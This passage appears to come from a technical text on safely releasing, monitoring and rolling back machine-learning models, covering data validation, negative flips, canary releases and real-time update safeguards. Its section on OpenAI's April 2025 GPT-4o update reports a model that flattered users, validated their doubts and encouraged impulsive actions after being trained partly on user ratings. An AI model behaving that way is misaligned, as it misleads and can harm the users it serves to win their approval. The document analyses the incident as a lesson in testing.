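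Comparing each day's data with earlier days can reveal these faults, but it also produces many false alarms. Meta's datasets can have more than 20,000 features, the separate measurements a model takes as input. With a three-sigma limit on each feature, about 54 of 20,000 would exceed it by chance on a normal day. An earlier system at Meta alerted engineers whenever the share of a feature's values that were present fell by more than 30%. It raised so many false alarms that the engineers silenced it. Blocking every suspicious update also causes a problem, because it leaves the old version in service, where it becomes outdated.

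Shankar and colleagues developed a method called GATE to make the alarms more precise:

1. For each feature, calculate six statistics a day, including the share of values present, the mean and the distance from the previous day's distribution.
2. Express each statistic as a number of standard deviations from its average over the previous seven days.
3. Group features that tend to change together, and average the deviations within each group.
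4. Compare the day's averages with those of the most similar earlier days without a failure, and raise an alarm if the distance is too large.

A single odd feature hardly changes its group's average, while a broken microphone affects a whole group at once. The groups also help engineers find the cause of a problem. In one incident, engineers had spent several days trying to find out why a model with more than 10,000 features had got worse. Most of the features had at least one abnormal statistic, but the most abnormal group contained many audio features, which pointed to a fault in the sound.

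Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram datasets, each covering about a month. They counted a day as a failure if the model's loss or calibration error rose above a limit, or if clicks fell by more than a set amount. They compared methods at the threshold where each caught 90% of the failures. GATE's precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 2.9 times that of an earlier method on one dataset and 1.3 times on the other. Scoring a day's data took about 5 seconds, or about 50 with the grouping step.

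The test lasted only a month. Under the strictest definition of failure, the first dataset had failures on 17% of days, or about five days, so one more or one fewer false alarm would noticeably change the precision. The second dataset had failures on 44% to 59% of days, depending on the definition, so even random alarms would be right about half the time, which leaves little room for improvement.

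A model still needs testing even if its data has been validated. In the conference version of the study, *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (2023), a new snapshot goes into service only if it is accurate enough on the holdout set and GATE finds no problem with the data.

### Testing on later data

If the factory chooses its holdout housings at random from the month it trains on, the training and holdout sets come from the same casting lots, lamps and inspectors. A model can then score well by learning details that will soon change. Testing on housings made after the training period is closer to how the model will be used.

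The newest housings are also the most valuable for training. If the factory keeps the last six days of housings for testing, the new version's training data is six days older on release, which lowers its performance by about 0.3 percentage points, based on the rate of ageing measured earlier. Engineers can train again on all the data after the test, but then they release a version they haven't tested.

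Another option is to freeze the training data and test on the verdicts that come in afterwards. At 250 verdicts a day, the factory has 1,000 test cases after four days and 10,000 after forty, so it needs to know how many are enough.

### Comparing the new version with the serving model

The most informative way to compare two versions is to run both on the same housings and count where they differ. Suppose the results are as follows:

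| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Serving model right | 93.5% | 2.5% |
| Serving model wrong | 1.5% | 2.5% |

The new version fixes 1.5% of cases and breaks 2.5%, so the error rate rises from 4% to 5%. The cases that both versions get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. If the two were equally good, each case on which they differ would be as likely to be fixed as broken, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the result is from an even split:

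z = (broken − fixed) / √(broken + fixed)

A value beyond about 2 in either direction would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The same percentages lead to very different conclusions at different sample sizes:

| Test cases | Fixed | Broken | z | Rise in error rate, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 150 | 250 | 5.0 | 0.6 to 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 15 | 25 | 1.6 | −0.2 to 2.2 points |

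With 10,000 cases, the new version is clearly worse. With 1,000, two equally good versions would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time, so the factory can't tell whether the new version is worse. It would need about 3,100 cases, or more than twelve days of verdicts, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

If the factory tested each version on different housings, one sample might happen to contain harder housings, and the factory would need about twice as many cases per version for the same precision.

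Engineers must also decide what to do when the result is unclear. If the release gate blocks only versions that are significantly worse, a test on 1,000 cases would let this one through about two times in three. A stricter gate could require evidence that the error rate hasn't risen by more than, say, half a point. But a version that was just as good as the old one, and also differed from it on 4% of housings, would then need about 6,100 cases to have an even chance of passing.

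Tolerating a small loss at each release also means that losses of a few tenths of a point could add up over 36 releases a year without any single comparison failing. Engineers can guard against this by also comparing each new version with an older snapshot on current housings.

### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. In the example, negative flips make up 2.5% of all cases. If the new version instead corrected 2.5% of cases and introduced errors in 1.5%, the error rate would fall from 4% to 3%, but the line would still make 15 new mistakes a day on 1,000 housings.

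These mistakes can matter even when the average improves. A plant may have adapted to the old model's weaknesses, for instance by sending one troublesome variant to a second inspector, but it has no such protection for variants that the old model judged well. The new mistakes may also be more serious than the old ones if the new version rejects fewer sound housings but misses more cracks.

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) formalised the idea of negative flips in *Positive-Congruent Training*, giving the example of photo software that starts mislabelling pictures it used to get right. They showed that flips can occur even when the data stays the same. They compared two copies of a 152-layer image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but their results differed on 10.4%. If half of those differences were negative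 flips, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on 5.2% of the images without improving overall accuracy.

Language models have the same problem. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates of openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Average accuracy rose by 4 to 20 percentage points. But on one set of short programming tasks, each new version failed 17 to 40 of the 121 to 296 tasks that its predecessor had solved.

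Sheng and Lu then looked for a signal that would reveal the flips without labels. The new version's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to the same answer helped more often. No signal was best for every task and update.

The signals were also weaker under realistic conditions. On one set of multiple-choice questions, confidence had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.85 for predicting flips among questions the old version had answered correctly. An operator without labels doesn't know which questions those are, and on all the questions the AUC was only 0.59 to 0.63.

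An operator could still send the riskiest requests back to the old version. In one update, sending back 10% of programming tasks fixed 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. That gain amounts to only about three of 164 tasks, and Sheng and Lu chose the signal for identifying risky tasks after seeing the results. In another update, the same approach caught 31% of the flips without a clear gain in accuracy, because the old version also failed tasks that the new one had learned to solve.

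### Training methods that reduce negative flips

Engineers can also train the new version to keep the old one's correct answers. Yan and colleagues do this with focal distillation, which adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = ordinary loss + (α + β · r) · d

Here d is the distance between the two versions' outputs for a training case, and r is 1 if the old version was right on that case and 0 if it was wrong. The weight α pulls the new version towards the old one on every case, and β adds to that pull on cases the old version got right.

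They tested the method on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by training the same kind of network twice:

| Method | Error rate of new version | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 30.3% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on cases the old version got right | 29.3% | 5.72% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.35% |
| Ensembles | 26.0% | 1.70% |

An ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained models. Here both the old and new versions were ensembles, which evened out many of the differences caused by random starting numbers. The new ensemble had about 16 times as many parameters as a single model, so it would need much more computation to run.

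In this test, the new version was trained on no new data, so staying close to the old one had almost no downside. A real update has to change some answers. If the customer tightens the scratch limit and inspectors correct the labels, the old version is wrong on the affected housings, so β no longer protects its answers there. But the weight α still pulls the new version towards the outdated rule, so engineers may need to reduce α when the specification changes.

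*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) tested a harder update, in which the new version also had to recognise additional classes. In a factory, these could be new types of fault. Without mitigation, 9.15% of ImageNet cases were negative flips, and the two forms of focal distillation reduced this only to 8.09% and 7.55%.

Their own method reduced negative flips to about 6%. During training, it adds a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes. The model has to overcome this bonus to identify an old class correctly, so it learns to separate the old classes more clearly. The bonus is removed when the model goes into service. To protect accuracy on the new classes, the model also learns from the correct outputs of two other models, the old version and a separate one trained on all the classes. One form of the method had 6.09% negative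 flips and an overall error rate of 32.8%, nearly the same error rate as with no attempt to reduce flips. The other had 6.02% negative flips, but its error rate was more than a percentage point higher.

For language models, *MUSCLE* (2024) trains an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, for each task after an update. This reduced negative flips by 40% on multiple-choice tasks and by 27% on summaries. The method needs only one version of the model in memory at a time, which matters when each version is very large.

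### Checking subgroups and known cases

A version that improves overall can still be unacceptable for one product. Suppose a holdout set of 10,000 housings contains 500 of one variant. The new version fixes 250 housings overall and breaks 150, but among those 500 it fixes 5 and breaks 30. The variant's error rate rises by five percentage points, and z is 4.2. A holdout set of 1,000 would contain only 50 housings of that variant, with perhaps three broken and none fixed. Even a version no better or worse than the old one would produce a split this uneven one time in four.

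With twenty variants, the operator can divide the 5% level by twenty to keep false alarms rare. This raises the limit for z from about 2 to about 3, which the z of the variant above still exceeds.

Engineers can keep a permanent set of known cases to test for rare but serious mistakes. The pump factory could store photographs of 200 cracked housings that earlier versions missed and require every new version to catch nearly all of them. The test is small enough to run in seconds, but it only covers faults that someone has already seen. Engineers also have to keep the photographs out of the training data, since a model that had memorised them would pass without having learned to recognise cracks.

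### Shadow runs

In a shadow run, the new version processes the live photographs and the software stores its outputs, but only the serving model's outputs control the line. This can reveal faults that tests on stored data miss. For example, the live software may resize photographs differently from the training software, or the new version may take too long when all the cameras send photographs at once.

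A shadow run can also greatly reduce the number of inspections needed for the paired comparison. When the only outputs are "accept" and "reject", exactly one version is right whenever the two disagree. In the example, they disagree on 40 of the 1,000 housings produced each day, so the factory can set those 40 aside for an inspector to check without knowing which version gave which output. The 3,100 housings needed for a reliable comparison contain only about 125 disagreements. The line produces those 3,100 housings in about three days, and the last verdicts arrive two days later. Checking randomly chosen housings would take more than twelve days.

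These checks show the difference between the versions but not the error rate of either, because nobody looks at housings on which both agree. If both versions have learned from the night-shift inspector's verdicts to pass shallow cracks, the comparison can't reveal it, so the factory still needs random audits.

A shadow run also can't show how people respond to the new outputs. If a new ranking model would pick different posts, users don't see them during the shadow run and so can't click on them. Inspectors may also become careless or overloaded when the share of rejects changes, which happens only once the line uses the new version.

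### Canary releases and staged rollout

A canary release lets the new version decide a small share of live cases. Suppose it gets 5% of the housings, or 50 a day, and its error rate is 10% instead of 4%. If inspectors check all 50, they have 200 verdicts after four days of production and two days of label delay. A three-sigma limit would then detect the fault about 80% of the time.

In those six days, the canary release would lead to about 18 extra wrong decisions. After a full release, the control chart described earlier would probably raise an alarm sooner, in about four days, but the new version would have made 240 extra wrong decisions by then. A canary release is a poor way to find small differences, because the factory would have to wait months to notice a one-point rise among 50 housings a day.

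If the canary is one production line that makes only one variant, it can't reveal problems with other variants. A random 5% of all housings is more representative, and the other 95% serve as a comparison group. If a bad delivery of castings arrives during the test, both groups receive it.

If the canary shows no problems, the operator can increase the share in stages, for example to 25% and then to all housings, pausing to check the results each time. *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems*, a 2025 conference talk by Lees and Martin Montull, describes how Meta does this for its advertising models, with thousands of experiments running at once. Before an experiment starts, an automatic validator runs the model on labelled data, checks its features and estimates the computing resources it needs, and can block the experiment. The experiment then goes through a canary stage and spreads gradually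 across isolated regions, with health checks along the way. Engineers monitor the predictions and have an emergency control called the "Big Red Button".

Isolation limits how much of the system a faulty model can harm. It also keeps the comparison fair, because an overloaded ranking server could otherwise slow down experiments that have no faults. The slides from the talk don't include how many faulty models each stage caught, so readers can't tell from them which stages are worth their delay.

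### Rollback

If a fault gets through, the operator can restore an earlier snapshot, along with the image-preparation software, rejection threshold and monitoring baselines that belong to it. If the new version came with a new threshold and engineers restore only the parameters, the old model may reject far too many housings. A trial rollback before each major release would reveal such mismatches.

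With releases every ten days, the previous version is about half a percentage point worse than a sound new one would be, because it is older. Restoring it is still worthwhile if the new version has a 10% error rate. But if a slight fault makes the new version only 0.3 points worse, the factory would do better to keep it until engineers have a corrected version.

After a rollback, the factory still has to find the housings that the faulty version passed, which it can do if it logged the version number with each output. It also has to keep any labels that depended on the faulty outputs out of the next training set.

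### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update of GPT-4o, the language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and by the next day the rollout was complete. The updated model was noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed four kinds of checks:

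- Automated tests measured mathematics, programming, chat performance, personality and general usefulness.
- Experienced staff talked to the model to judge how it behaved.
- Safety tests looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could cause, and for bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health.
- An A/B test gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version.

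The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But none of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed this impression against the test results and user ratings, and released the update.

More test users would probably not have helped. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a test on even 0.1% of them would have included half a million people. But the ratings measured whether users liked an answer, and people often like flattery. The update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. An A/B test that relies on ratings is unlikely to reveal sycophancy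 in a model that was trained to get good ratings.

Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination. A factory could have a similar problem if it tested a new camera setting and a new training set separately but released them together, so separate tests don't replace a test of the complete version.

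OpenAI monitored use of the model and read user feedback over the two days after the rollout, and by Sunday, 27 April, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. It began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. OpenAI has since said it will add tests for sycophancy, let behaviour problems block a release even when other results are good, and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first.

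### Anthropic's degraded responses of August and September 2025

A different failure affected Anthropic's Claude language models. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traces weeks of poor responses to three bugs in the software and servers that run the models, rather than to the models' parameters.

The first began on 5 August 2025, when the system started sending about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed work greatly increased the number of misdirected requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated bad responses while others noticed nothing.

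Deployments on 25 and 26 August introduced two more bugs. A wrong setting on servers with one type of chip occasionally caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in English answers, or obvious errors in program code. The other bug appeared when a change to the software that picks each next word from the model's probabilities exposed an old compiler fault, which sometimes removed the most probable word from consideration. Engineers had removed a workaround that had been hiding the fault, because they thought they had fixed its cause.

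Anthropic normally checked changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures. Its engineers also tried the models by hand and deployed changes to small canary groups first. The evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

A problem that affects a small share of requests is hard to see in an average. Suppose 5% of answers are normally bad and misrouting raises this to 25% for 0.8% of requests. The overall rate rises by only 0.16 points, and an audit would need about 71,000 labelled answers to measure the rate that precisely. Measuring each type of server separately would show the difference with a few hundred labelled answers from the affected servers.

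Anthropic learned of the problem from its users. The first complaints in early August looked like normal variation, and Anthropic began investigating only when they became more frequent towards the end of the month. The three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with a change made that day to how work was distributed.

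Anthropic deployed a routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the bug appeared. On 2 September it reversed the setting that had inserted foreign characters, and between 4 and 12 September, depending on the model, it reversed the word-selection change. Its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported mitigations for all the causes by 12 September. Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users, because a test on a correctly configured server can't detect requests that go to the wrong one.

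### Monitoring from one release to the next

The days after a release need closer monitoring than the rest of the cycle. If the new version raises the error rate from 4% to 5%, the control chart takes about 44 days to raise an alarm, and by then the factory has released four more versions. The factory can instead reverse the shadow run by keeping the old version running in the background after the release. If inspectors continue to check the 40 or so daily disagreements between the two versions, they can tell that the new one is worse in about five days.

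Operators should also watch for faults in the surrounding software at all times, because these can appear without a new model, as they did at Anthropic. This is easier when the model is fixed. If the software sends the same 200 stored photographs through each live camera computer every hour, the scores should stay the same apart from tiny rounding differences. A larger change means something other than the housings has changed. A language model that chooses words at random needs repeated runs and a statistical comparison instead. If engineers record changes to routing, thresholds and settings on the same timeline as model releases, they can quickly see what happened just before an alarm.

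Later in the cycle, the main concern is ageing. The factory expects the model to lose about 0.05 points a day and has allowed for this in its release schedule, so a loss of half a point after ten days is no reason for an alarm. To detect a much faster decline, for example after the customer changes the specification, the factory needs the hourly share of rejects as well as random audits and the CUSUM.

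Engineers shouldn't reset the CUSUM's running total at every release. If the error rate rises to 5.5%, it takes about 2,100 labelled housings to trigger an alarm, which means more than ten days including the label delay. If the total is reset every ten days, a fault that persists from one version to the next could go unnoticed for months.

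## Guarding a model that updates in real time

Real-time updates leave no days for shadow runs and canary releases, so software has to check each change on its way into the serving model. The pump line gets only 250 verdicts a day, so a video app is a better example here. It shows people 10,000 videos a minute, and for each video its model predicts the chance of a click. An update based on one of those videos goes through six stages:

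| Stage | Time taken | How the software can stop a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Log the output and the inputs behind it | Under a second | Reject records with missing or impossible values |
| Wait for a click and join it to the record | 15 minutes | Hold examples back if the share of clicks jumps |
| Score the example before learning from it | Milliseconds | Pause learning if errors rise |
| Change the parameters in the training copy | Milliseconds | Limit the size of the change |
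| Send the changed parameters to the serving machines | Seconds | Test the changed model first, or stop sending |
| Use the new parameters for the next video | Immediately | Restore an earlier snapshot |

The wait is long because the software can record a click immediately but needs time to determine that a video won't get one. After the wait, an unchecked change can reach every user within seconds.

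### Scoring and automatic rollback at Weibo

*WeiPS* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system of this kind at Weibo, a Chinese social network. The training machines put changed parameters in a queue, and the serving machines fetched them. Sending the changes took seconds, while joining clicks to records took minutes. Within ten seconds, at least 90% of changes were to parameters that had already changed, so collecting changes for a few seconds before sending them saved most of the network traffic. That pause would also leave time for a simple check, such as a search for invalid numbers.

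WeiPS uses prequential evaluation, scoring each example before the model learns from it. Yu, Chu and colleagues explain that a stored test set soon stops resembling current traffic, and that keeping examples out of training loses feedback, a loss that matters most for new items and infrequent users. Google evaluates its search-advertising model the same way. *On the Factory Floor* (Anil, Gadanho and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model needs no holdout set and can therefore learn from all its data.

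These scores can miss faults because WeiPS scores the predictions of the training copy but converts the parameters into a different form for serving. If the conversion went wrong, users would get bad recommendations while the scores stayed good. The operator should therefore also score the stored outputs that users received.

WeiPS returns to an earlier snapshot when a measure passes a threshold. It can first smooth the measure over several readings, because a single bad reading can be a false alarm. If each five-minute window has a 1% chance of looking bad when nothing is wrong, the operator would get nearly three false alarms a day from 288 windows. Requiring three bad windows in a row would cut this to about one in ten years if the windows were independent, though a busy evening can affect several in a row.

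The software then restores either the latest stable snapshot or the one with the best past score. The latest one may already contain the fault, because the labels that would reveal it haven't arrived. The best score may come from a time, such as three in the morning, when users were easier to predict. Testing the snapshots on the same recent examples would give a fairer comparison. The paper reports no measurements, so it's unknown how often these automatic rollbacks helped.

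### Faults that a quick check can catch

A model that updates in real time can still be tested on a holdout set. In 2024, Meta described its Snapshot Validator, which tests every new snapshot of a model on holdout data to determine whether it can serve. Meta says the tool reduced snapshot corruption by 74% in two years and protected more than 90% of its advertising ranking models without slowing their real-time updates. Meta doesn't say how it defines corruption, how many faulty snapshots still got through or how many good ones the tool blocked.

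Newer systems also check quickly. By 2025, teams at Meta could run the light check described earlier, then spend one minute monitoring the first machines to receive an update. *Trinity* (2026), a recommendation system for new users, accepts a new snapshot only if its AUC rises and its calibration worsens by no more than a small tolerance. The AUC requirement is strict because a snapshot exactly as good as the old one would fail it about half the time, leaving the older model in service.

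Cursor, which makes programming software, updates more slowly, producing a new snapshot of its coding model from live use every five hours. An online course by Daily Dose of Data Science reports that each candidate snapshot goes through test suites before release.

These checks use labels that already exist, so computing time is rarely the obstacle. They can't find faults that show up only in labels yet to come:

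| Fault | Evidence needed | Earliest detection |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters that aren't valid numbers | The snapshot itself | Seconds |
| The same score for every video | Recent inputs | Seconds |
| Predicted clicks 25% too high | Recent labelled examples | Minutes |
| Bad predictions for a trend that has just begun | Clicks on those videos | At least 15 minutes |
| More clicks now, but fewer users next week | Later visits | Days |
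| Cracked pump housings passed as sound | Inspectors' verdicts | Two days |
| The same wrong labels in training and holdout data | Independent labels | At the next audit |

Smaller faults also take longer to detect. If users click on 5% of videos, a model that predicts 25% too many clicks has an even chance of crossing a three-sigma limit after about 2,700 labelled outputs. A model that predicts 0.5% too many needs about 6.8 million outputs to have the same chance, which is more than 11 hours of the app's traffic.

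In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much corrupted data their software could catch without labels. It checks the inputs for shifted averages, missing values, frozen readings and unusual jumps between successive values. On flight data in which they replaced values at random, it caught 99.9% of the corrupted cases and flagged no clean ones. They also changed the units of some values and deleted others in a way designed to escape the check. The software then caught only 0.5% of the corrupted cases, although the corruption raised the error rate by 4.1 percentage points.

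A canary test, which tried the new version on live cases, was supposed to catch the rest. The new version handled 20% of cases and then all of them, and software restored the old version if the new one did worse. On the subtly corrupted data, the software rolled back an update after the corruption in 22 of 30 runs. Even so, accuracy over the whole stream was nearly five points lower than with a simple rule that retrained the model after every drift alarm and released it unchecked. The canary test was only part of the reason, because the full set of rules also trained the model on fewer labelled cases.

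In a cleaner comparison, Sadeghian and colleagues added only the canary test to that simple rule. When retraining used few resources, the total score fell on 11 of 13 data streams, partly because the test rejected many new versions that would have helped. This is a reason to avoid overly strict gates. But the score counted every mistake equally, so the experiment couldn't measure the value of preventing one very damaging failure.

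### How far a bad update spreads

Suppose a faulty update reaches the video app at 12:00. Labels for its outputs start arriving at 12:15, and the alarm needs three bad five-minute windows, so it goes off at 12:30. By then the faulty model has produced

10,000 · (15 + 3 · 5) = 300,000 outputs

Most of these may still be right. If the fault raises the error rate by two percentage points, there are 6,000 extra mistakes. The operator can reduce the number of affected outputs in several ways:

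| Arrangement | Minutes until the alarm | Outputs affected |
|---|---|---|
| Three five-minute windows | 30 | 300,000 |
| Three one-minute windows | 18 | 180,000 |
| One five-minute window of scores, without labels | 5 | 50,000 |
| Three five-minute windows, with the update limited to 5% of traffic | 30 | 15,000 |

Each option has a drawback. One-minute windows contain a fifth as many cases as five-minute windows, so they miss smaller faults. An alarm on the scores misses any fault that leaves their distribution unchanged. Limiting the update to 5% of traffic at first delays it by half an hour for the other 95%.

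The faulty model also keeps serving while the software restores the old one. *Ekko* (2022) describes a system that Tencent uses for services with more than a billion users. To return the model to its state one minute earlier, reloading all of it took 1,157 seconds, while restoring only the parameters that had changed in that minute took 6.4 seconds. At the video app's rate, the faulty model would produce about 193,000 more outputs during the full reload, compared with about 1,100 during the partial restore. These times exclude detecting the fault, which would take far longer than 6.4 seconds in this example.

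### Keeping snapshots long enough

When the alarm goes off at 12:30, every snapshot from the past half hour contains the fault. The operator needs one from before 12:00, and with a snapshot every ten minutes, the newest sound one could be almost ten minutes older than the fault. The snapshots therefore have to go back at least

label delay + detection time + response time + time between snapshots

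With an automatic response, this is 15 + 15 + 0 + 10 = 40 minutes. If a person needs an hour to confirm the alarm, it is 100 minutes.

Recovering from smaller faults requires a longer history of snapshots because these faults take longer to detect. The model that overpredicts clicks by 0.5% could run for half a day before an alarm, and a fall in weekly visits takes even longer to show up. One solution is to keep snapshots every ten minutes for two hours, every hour for two days and every day for a month. These 90 snapshots would take up about 10 terabytes at 113 gigabytes each, the size of the model in Ekko's rollback test. WeiPS similarly saves snapshots to local disks at intervals that can be shorter than an hour and to remote storage every few hours or days.

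The operator also has to know which snapshots are sound. Ekko marks the model's state at each moment as healthy, corrupted or uncertain. Separate machines log recent changes and add them to a healthy copy only after monitoring has cleared the period they come from. The restore point must be no later than the last confirmed healthy moment and must lie outside every known period of corruption, since even an old snapshot may come from an earlier fault.

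A rollback has to restore the training copy as well as the serving machines, because the training copy's next update would otherwise send the faulty parameters out again. Ekko stops training updates for the model, restores the old values and resumes updates only when the model's measures are back to normal. Snapshots for training also need to include the optimiser's internal values, which serving doesn't use.

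### Replaying data without the fault

A model restored from a snapshot lacks all the updates made since then. WeiPS saves the position in its queue of parameter changes with each snapshot, so it can resume from there. A snapshot of the training copy also needs to record the position in the training data. But if the fault came from the data, replaying everything since the snapshot would reintroduce it.

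Suppose an app release for one brand of phone starts reporting a click on every video at 11:45. The software joins the first false clicks to their records at 12:00, and the model begins to overrate those videos for everyone. Other users' clicks set off the alarm at 12:30, and engineers correct the app at 12:40. The recovery would then have four steps:

1. Restore the training and serving copies from the 11:50 snapshot.
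2. Replay the examples that the software joined between 11:50 and 12:00.
3. Skip those it joined between 12:00 and 12:55.
4. Resume normal learning at 12:55.

The faulty stretch ends 15 minutes after the repair because false clicks from 12:39 don't become training examples until 12:54. If engineers can identify the affected phones, they can leave out only the examples from those phones and keep most of the hour's data. If the cause was a wrong setting in the training software, the data is sound, and they can correct the setting and replay all of it.

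How long retraining should stay off after a rollback depends on what triggered the rollback. If the trigger was corrupted inputs, Sadeghian and colleagues block retraining until 200 clean cases arrive in a row or a time limit passes. If it was poor accuracy, the block is shorter, and a further severe loss of accuracy can lift it early if the inputs are clean and there are enough labels. On one artificial stream, which they added after seeing earlier results, these separate rules let the model adapt again after a corruption, while a single fixed waiting time kept retraining blocked.

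### Tracing the fault with HawkEye

A rollback gives engineers time, but the restored model becomes more out of date while they look for the cause. Meta built HawkEye, a tool that guides the search. It starts with the product measure that has fallen, such as clicks, and looks for models whose predictions got worse at the same time. Then it compares when the problem started with when each model's snapshots went into service, which usually narrows the search to a few candidates.

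From there, HawkEye checks three possible causes. It ranks the input features by how closely their changes match the change in predictions, and traces suspicious ones back through the software that produced them. It also compares the snapshot's parameters with those of earlier, stable snapshots, because a large difference points to bad training data or a training run that went out of control. Finally, it shows statistics for the training data, and engineers can pause the data source involved before it affects more snapshots.

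Matching changes in inputs to changes in predictions is fast but can mislead, since the two may change together by chance. HawkEye therefore also removes features from the calculation and measures how the predictions change, which gives stronger evidence but takes longer. Meta credits HawkEye with "order of magnitude" improvements in debugging time, while its 2024 account says that better tools for explaining models, including HawkEye, halved the time to find a cause. Meta gives no hours for either claim.

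### Limiting each step

A training step changes the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the error on the latest examples. One strange example can cause a very large step. Gradient clipping prevents this by shrinking the gradient g, the list of suggested changes, whenever its length exceeds a limit c:

new parameters = old parameters − η · g · min(1, c / length of g)

Here η is the learning rate, which scales every step. If η is 0.01 and c is 1, no step can be longer than 0.01. Many training methods rescale the gradient after clipping it, so the operator has to limit the final step instead. Meta reports that gradient clipping improved its models' performance, though it gives no figures.

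Clipping protects well against a single bad example but poorly against many that push the model in the same direction. Suppose the pump model learns from 250 verdicts a day. If the steps point in random directions, they largely cancel out and move the model about 0.16 from its starting point. If the night-shift inspector's mistakes push every step the same way, the model moves 2.5, even though each step is within the same limit. A tighter limit would slow this drift, but it would also slow learning after a real change in the specification.

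Operators can also change inputs gradually. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) describes a system that fades features in or out. Engineers first test how fast a change the model can tolerate, then watch normalized entropy and business metrics during the rollout. They can restore the original inputs at any point without retraining.

### Running a reference model

Ekko compares the serving model with a copy that learns from the same data several minutes later and usually handles less than 1% of traffic. If clicks fall for both, the audience has probably changed. If clicks fall only for the serving model, its latest updates may be faulty.

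The delay determines which faults the comparison can reveal. With a ten-minute delay, the copy starts learning from the false clicks at 12:10, so the two models differ for only ten minutes, too short for an alarm that needs three five-minute windows. A 15-minute delay would be just long enough, and with a delay of more than 30 minutes, the copy would still be unaffected when the alarm goes off at 12:30. A slow fault would reach any delayed copy before an alarm went off, so the operator also needs a frozen reference model from the last full test.

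A small share of traffic also gives noisy results. In five minutes, 1% of the video app's traffic is 500 outputs, which get about 25 clicks, and the click count varies by about five by chance. The comparison is much more precise if both models score the same videos, as in a shadow run. Tencent's services have far more traffic, so even 1% may be plenty.

Healthy copies of the same model disagree on some cases, so the operator should measure how much they disagree before setting a limit on disagreement. An up-to-date model should also disagree with an old one after a real change. In tests by Sadeghian and colleagues, a rule based on disagreement alone would have rejected correct new models after the true answers reversed. Their alarm, which uses no labels, therefore goes off only if the new model also gives the same answer to every case while the old model's answers still vary.

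### Forgetting older patterns

A model that keeps learning can get worse at something it no longer sees. Suppose the pump line works for one customer for three weeks and then returns to another with different tolerances. Each training step improves the model for the current customer, and nothing in the new data protects what it learned about the previous one. In a simple model that gives each new verdict a weight of 0.001 and shrinks the older weights to match, 250 verdicts a day for 21 days would leave the earlier data with

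0.999⁵²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

of its original weight. A neural network doesn't forget by such a neat formula, but it faces the same problem. Prequential evaluation gives no warning because none of the other customer's housings arrive during those weeks.

The factory can keep a holdout set for each customer and test the current model on all of them every night. It can mix stored examples from the other customer into each day's training, or save a snapshot at the end of each contract and restore it when the customer returns. Old examples can make the model less accurate if a specification has changed since the factory stored them.

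Updating too slowly can be a bigger danger than forgetting. On data from an insect sensor with recurring changes, Sadeghian and colleagues found that replacing the model every 2,700 cases with one trained on recent data gave about 54% accuracy. Their full system of checks and waiting periods gave about 44%, and a model that was never updated gave about 17%. On weather data with artificial reversals every 2,253 cases, training and checking a new version took about 6,390 cases, so the pattern had changed by the time the new version arrived. In 25 of 30 runs, the full system did worse than a model without updates. They didn't test restoring an old snapshot when its pattern came back, which might suit such data better.

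### What output monitoring must cover

The operator must be able to trace every output to the version of the model that produced it. A model that changes every second has 86,400 versions a day, too many to save in full. The software can instead save a snapshot every ten minutes and log the changes in between, so that engineers can rebuild any version later. Each output record then needs the number of the last change made to the model, the rejection threshold, and the versions of the software that prepares the inputs.

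Meta found that many recommendation models still predict well when a serving machine has a mixture of old and new parameters. It therefore began to send partial updates every 15 minutes, sometimes containing only the most important 10% of parameters, and full snapshots less often. *QuickUpdate* (2024) describes the same approach. With partial updates, two machines can give different answers to the same request, so each record must also identify the machine and the version of each part of the model.

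*RecoGEM* (2026) avoids mixing old and new versions by preparing and testing the next version separately, then switching all new requests to it at once. The system handles up to 60,000 requests a second. An earlier method that loaded updates directly into the serving machines made the slowest responses two to three times slower during updates.

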